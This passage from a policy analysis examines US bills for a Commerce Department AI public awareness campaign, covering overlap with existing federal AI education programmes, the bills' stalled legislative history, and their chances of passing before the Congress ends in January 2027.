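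Representatives Valerie Foushee and Zach Nunn filed the Expanding AI Voices Act on 20 January, the same day as the House bill. The act would make permanent the NSF's ExpandAI programme, which helps colleges that do little AI research build up their capacity. Institutions outside the top 100 for federal research spending would get priority, according to the Office of Rep. Zach Nunn's *Nunn Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Broaden AI Research and Workforce Pipeline* (2026). In June the Science Committee voted down Foushee's amendment to add the programme to a different NSF bill. The AIP's *Expanding AI Voices Act of 2026* (2026) records the Senate version, introduced on 21 July.

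All three bills would strengthen federal agencies' work with people they already serve, but would do little for a retired person who wants to know whether to trust a chatbot.

### Who and what is left out

Roughly 100 million American adults, including most retired people, don't have a job. The executive order mentions "lifelong learners", but most of its instructions concern schools, teachers and job training. One exception is an instruction for the Agriculture Department to use the Cooperative Extension System, a network of local education offices, for AI education.

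Libraries can also reach people outside school and work. The Institute of Museum and Library Services (2026) awarded about $4.2 million to eight AI projects, an average of about $520,000 each. Several of these projects train librarians or teach children, so any benefit to older adults will mostly come later, when the trained librarians start helping them.

Retired people can also take the Labor Department's course, and most of its exercises, such as asking for recipes based on a photograph of the fridge, are unrelated to work. The gap in what the course teaches is harder to close. The department defines AI literacy as the ability to use and evaluate AI responsibly, with a focus on tools that generate text and images. The awareness bill's definition also covers deciding whether to use AI and being exposed to AI without choosing it. Someone who is refused a loan by a bank's software, or a grandmother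 who hears a cloned voice, isn't using AI in the Labor Department's sense.

People also have no single place to look for federal advice on AI. Ruth, the grandmother in the scam example, could get advice on fake calls from the FTC, on chatbots from the Labor Department and on a refused loan from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, if she knew that all three dealt with AI. The White House's *AI education* page is mainly for young people. The awareness bill would require Commerce to put all the campaign's materials on a website, but it wouldn't require the site to include other agencies' materials, so Ruth might still have to check several sites.

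Finally, the awareness bill would address a gap in measurement by requiring baseline data and yearly reports to Congress. Even if the required indicators are weak, this is more than any of the existing federal programmes has published. The executive order directs the Labor Department to set targets for how many young people take part in certain training programmes, but not for what they learn.

### Duplication or coordination?

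A skeptic could argue that the government already has a basic AI course, a scam-warning service, a network of business advisers and a task force to coordinate AI education, and that Commerce would have to find money to duplicate much of this. A new campaign could also make official advice less consistent. People would have good reason to ignore both the campaign and Labor's course if one told them to keep their finances out of chatbots while the other encouraged them to paste in their monthly expenses.

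The bill's supporters could answer that nobody is coordinating the federal work that matters most to consumers. The task force's job is education and workforce training, and the order does not name the FTC as a member. Commerce could put the FTC's scam advice, Labor's lessons and a guide to legal rights on one website, then advertise it on television and radio to people who wouldn't sign up for a course.

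The bill is poorly designed for this. Its list of officials to consult omits the Secretary of Labor and the FTC. Labor's omission is understandable in the companion, which senators introduced ten months before the text course began. But Barragán and Obernolte's version dates from January 2026, after the Labor Department had begun promoting AI training. Commerce would have to coordinate with other "relevant" agencies, which should include these two, but it couldn't make either change its advice.

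The GAO review of existing programmes in Blunt Rochester's 2024 bill would have helped to settle the question, but the later text dropped it.

The bill would duplicate existing federal lessons on the basics but add something useful in almost every other area. Commerce would get the most from a small budget by writing few new lessons. It could link to Labor's course, once Labor has fixed the privacy advice, and spend the savings on warning older people about scams and testing whether the warnings work.

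Other legislation could overlap with the bill without making it redundant. In June the House Science Committee also approved the Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act, which would have NIST support research and standards for tools that show where digital content came from. The awareness campaign could then teach people to use those tools.

### Could Commerce start without a new law?

Commerce could probably run most of the campaign without a new law. The Labor Department cited two of the administration's policy plans, and no new law, when it announced its AI course. Commerce could rely on its general duty to promote business, as it did for its economic education campaign in the 1970s. Helping people choose and use AI products fits that duty well. Warnings about cloned voices and advice on job discrimination fit it less well, but Commerce could link to the agencies that handle those issues.

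The president could also order the Commerce Department to run a campaign, or the chair of the task force could invite the department to join. Either would be much quicker than passing a bill.

The bill would require Commerce to run a campaign that it can already choose to run. Without a law, the Secretary could drop the campaign without Congress's approval, and a new president can revoke an executive order in a day. Under the bill, Commerce would have to continue the campaign until the five years were up, cover scams, legal rights and the limitations of AI products, and report the results to Congress. When Castleman and colleagues complained that the Labor Department had left out AI's effects on workers, they couldn't point to a law that required it to include them. If Commerce left out a topic the bill requires, critics could cite the bill.

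The bill would also remove most doubt about whether Commerce could spend its existing money on topics less related to business, but it would not provide more money. Congress could instead use an annual spending bill to provide money and instruct Commerce to report results, though it would normally have to do so again every year.

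## How far has the bill got, and can it still become law?

Both current bills are still in committee, and the latest public records list no committee action on either since its introduction. If Congress doesn't pass one of them by 3 January 2027, when its two-year term ends, both will lapse, as the 2024 bill did. The campaign has a better chance as a new bill in the next Congress or as part of a larger law.

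| Date | Bill | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 20 June 2024 | The 2024 bill | Young and Schatz introduced it |
| 31 July 2024 | The 2024 bill | The Senate Commerce Committee approved it |
| 18 December 2024 | The 2024 bill | The committee sent it to the full Senate |
| 3 January 2025 | The 2024 bill | It lapsed without a vote |
| 8 May 2025 | The Senate companion | Young, Schatz, Rounds and Kelly introduced it |
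| 4 November 2025 | The Senate companion | Two more senators joined |
| 20 January 2026 | The House bill | Barragán and Obernolte introduced it |
| 3 January 2027 | Both current bills | They lapse unless Congress has passed one |

### The 2024 bill got the furthest

The idea had powerful backers from the start. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill would require Commerce to launch AI public awareness campaign* (2024), the 2024 bill was based on a proposal in a framework that a bipartisan group of senators had released a month earlier. Republicans Todd Young and Mike Rounds wrote the framework with Democrats Martin Heinrich and Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill 41 days after its introduction.

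The official record is unclear about whether the committee approved the bill with an amendment. According to the bill's history on govinfo, the government's publishing site, the committee approved it "without amendment" in July, but the committee's chair, Maria Cantwell, reported it "with an amendment" in December. The Congressional Record for the day she reported it also mentions the amendment.

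The committee's amendment only added a closing bracket after a legal citation in the passage on colleges. It left the rest of the introduced text unchanged, including the misspelling "activitiy" in the passage on fraud. The committee therefore endorsed the campaign as Young and Schatz had designed it. The record gives no vote count, so it doesn't show whether any members disagreed.

Cantwell reported the bill 140 days after the committee approved it. Part of the delay may have been spent waiting for the Congressional Budget Office's estimate, which came out on 6 December. The bill then went onto the Senate's calendar, which lists measures the full Senate may take up but doesn't guarantee them a vote. The Congress had only 16 days left, including Christmas. The Senate never voted on the bill, and AGORA now lists it as defunct.

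### Support from both parties, but no progress

The Senate companion has broader support than the 2024 bill had. According to the tracker PolicyRisk, Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Democrat, and John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, joined it on 4 November 2025, giving it three sponsors from each party. Much of the text comes from Blunt Rochester's own 2024 House bill. She, Young and Schatz all sit on the Senate Commerce Committee, which has the bill.

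Despite all this, the committee has not marked up the bill. In June 2026, 13 months after the bill was introduced, BillTrack50 still listed its referral to committee as the last action. Ted Cruz of Texas replaced Cantwell as chair after Republicans won control of the Senate in November 2024, so he decides whether the committee takes up the bill.

The House bill has much less support. According to PolicyRisk, Obernolte was still its only cosponsor in May 2026, and in June BillTrack50 listed no activity after 20 January. In September the official catalogue of the U.S. Congress had only the text as introduced. If the Energy and Commerce Committee had reported the bill, the catalogue would normally have a second version.

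Low priority, rather than opposition, seems to be holding the bill back. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The bill provides no new money and sets no new rules for companies, so few people have a reason to block it, but committee chairs also have little reason to put it ahead of other AI bills.

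### What would have to happen by 3 January

The fastest way to pass the campaign this Congress would be to use the Senate companion:

1. The Senate takes the bill out of committee and passes it by unanimous consent.
2. The House passes the Senate's bill under suspension of the rules, which doesn't require the House committee to act first.
3. The president signs it.

The first two steps could take less than a week if leaders in both chambers wanted the bill. The House would have to accept the Senate's wording, because any change would send the bill back to the Senate. The president could sign after 3 January if his ten days to act had not run out. But if he did nothing and Congress had adjourned, the bill would die by pocket veto.

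Either bill could still pass, because Congress often passes uncontroversial bills in batches in its last weeks. But the 2024 bill failed even though it had committee approval in the last weeks of that Congress, and neither current bill has been approved by a committee. In recent Congresses only about 2 percent of bills have become law in their own right. The chance that either of these does so by 3 January is probably below 1 percent.

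### Starting again in 2027

A reintroduced bill gets a new number and goes to committee again. It does not keep the old bill's cosponsors or any committee approval the old bill had received.

The text would need little work. All the deadlines run from the day the bill becomes law or the day the campaign starts, so the sponsors wouldn't have to change any dates. They could also fix some of the bill's weaknesses, for instance by adding the Labor Department and the Federal Trade Commission to the list of officials to consult. Young and Schatz made much larger changes to the bill between 2024 and 2025.

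Introducing the bill early in the next Congress would help. Young introduced the Senate companion four months after the 2024 bill lapsed, and the House bill followed eight months later, more than halfway through the Congress. If sponsors in both chambers introduced the bill in January 2027, each would have nearly two years to pass it.

Most of the senators involved will still be in office after January 2027. The terms of Young, Schatz and Kelly run until January 2029 and Blunt Rochester's until 2031, so their seats are not up for election in November 2026. The terms of Rounds, Cornyn and all House members end in January 2027, so Representatives Barragán and Obernolte can reintroduce the bill only if they are re-elected. Any other member could introduce the same text instead.

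The elections also matter because the majority party in each chamber chooses the committee chairs. The 2024 bill got through committee in six weeks under Cantwell, while the current one has not moved under Cruz. That single comparison isn't enough to conclude that a Democratic chair would help the bill. In 2024 the Senate had just published a plan for AI that included the campaign, and Cantwell's committee was handling several related bills together. She reported one of them, on voluntary guidelines for checking AI systems, on the same day as the campaign bill.

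### Could it become part of a larger bill?

Congress often enacts small measures by adding them to large bills that it has to pass, such as the annual defense bill. The law that defines AI for the awareness bill passed this way, as part of the defense act for 2021. If Congress did the same with the awareness bill, the campaign would not need its own markup or floor vote.

Obernolte has sponsored two wide-ranging AI proposals that could have included the campaign, as well as a narrower bill drawn from one of them.

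| | Date in 2026 | Form | AI education measures | Awareness campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Leadership in AI Act | 27 April | Introduced as H.R. 8516 | Schools, colleges, small businesses | No |
| Great American AI Act | 4 June | Discussion draft | Schools, colleges | No |
| FRONTIER Act | 23 July | Introduced as H.R. 9925 | None reported | None reported |

The *American Leadership in AI Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) does not mention a public awareness campaign in any of its 38 section headings, but parts of the bill overlap with one. NIST would have to develop or identify AI guidance for small businesses and work with the Small Business Administration to distribute it through the same kind of advisers that the campaign would use. The bill would also establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in law, and one of the center's listed purposes is to increase understanding of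 AI's reliability and safety problems, including among the public. That is close to public education, but the center could do it through technical reports without advertising anything.

The American Leadership in AI Act would raise the penalties for fraud committed with AI. It would also let victims of intimate deepfakes sue anyone who knowingly made or shared them for $150,000, or $250,000 if the case involved assault, stalking or harassment. The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not give victims this right to sue. These measures would complement the campaign, since they could punish scammers but would not teach people to check a suspicious call by hanging up and calling back.

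The education measures in the Great American AI Act draft are also aimed at students and teachers, and would not reach someone like a retired person at home. According to a summary from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, they include scholarships, research on AI lessons, up to eight "Centers of AI Excellence" at community colleges and technical schools, and a support network for teachers in rural and low-income areas. The draft would also add questions on AI use to several federal surveys. The answers might give a future campaign some useful background data, but they would not show how well people understand AI.

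Obernolte and Trahan released the draft to collect comments before introducing a bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). The FRONTIER Act followed seven weeks later. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the draft. Ripon Advance describes the bill as concentrating on the oversight of developers, so education seems to have been dropped along with most of the draft's other subjects.

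Oddly, the two larger proposals leave out the campaign, which Obernolte had cosponsored only months earlier. The April package may omit it because it follows the recommendations of the House's AI task force, while the campaign came from the Senate's framework. This doesn't explain the June draft, which took in several other bills, including one of Young's, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, according to DLA Piper. Most likely the campaign was not a priority for the people choosing what to include.

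A committee could still add the campaign to the April package at a markup. The package went to seven House committees, including Energy and Commerce, which has the House bill, and Science, where Obernolte chairs a subcommittee. But referral to so many committees can slow a bill down. In September the package was still in the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *American Leadership in AI Act*, and Obernolte was the only Republican among its five sponsors. The package will also lapse on 3 January.

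A larger bill could also tie the campaign to disputes unrelated to public education. The June draft would override state laws on AI model development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that labor unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats opposed it within days. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove an earlier attempt to restrict state AI laws from a budget bill. That section would have tied federal money to a pause in those laws (Bill Sponsor, *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360*). If leaders attached the awareness campaign to a similar measure, the campaign's support in both parties probably wouldn't be enough to get it passed.

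### A first step or a distraction?

Some members of Congress argue for starting with AI measures that both parties already accept. When Lieu and Obernolte introduced the April package, they described it as the product of consensus and as evidence that "serious, forward-looking policymaking is still possible", according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. They weren't talking about the awareness campaign, but the argument fits it even better because the campaign would put no duties on companies and its sponsors in each chamber are evenly split between the parties.

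In a January release from Rep. Nanette Barragán's office, Barragán and Obernolte made a case for the campaign that doesn't depend on it leading to anything else. For example, a grandmother who learns to call her grandson back before sending money is safer even if Congress never regulates AI developers.

Others worry that Congress will pass mild measures instead of binding ones. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, is president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favors stronger AI safeguards. He called the April package thoughtful but argued that it could not replace state laws that protect people from AI. He accused the White House and the technology industry of lobbying to replace those laws with voluntary commitments. If the package was a first step toward a national framework, he argued, the framework itself must begin with mandatory testing.

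Even binding rules may not satisfy such critics. The June draft would have required audits of the largest developers, but a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

These critics were discussing larger bills. The awareness campaign doesn't seem to have distracted anyone so far, and Congress has spent almost no time on it. Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act six months after the House bill, so his support for public education didn't stop him from proposing rules. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), members had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI by 4 December 2026, and none had become law. There is no sign that the awareness bill is holding them up.

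The case for the campaign as a first step is weak too. Passing it would bring members little closer to agreement on regulation, because they can support it without settling disputes such as who should audit AI developers and whether states may set their own rules. The 2024 bill never reached a vote, even though it was easy to agree on and had support from both parties.

Carson's concern would apply much more strongly if leaders combined the campaign with voluntary standards and a broad ban on state AI laws. They could then present the package as consumer protection, even though people in states such as Colorado would lose rights the campaign was supposed to teach them about.

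According to Transformer, each of the three proposals would create an AI regulator inside the Commerce Department. If Congress passed one of them along with an unfunded awareness campaign, the regulator and the campaign could compete for the same experts. The campaign would probably cost little compared with NIST's budget, so this risk is a reason to fund it separately rather than to reject it.

The sponsors could address much of Carson's concern by restoring the finding from Blunt Rochester's 2024 bill that education can't replace companies' responsibility for safe products. The finding would not bind anyone, but it would make the campaign harder to use as an excuse for not regulating.
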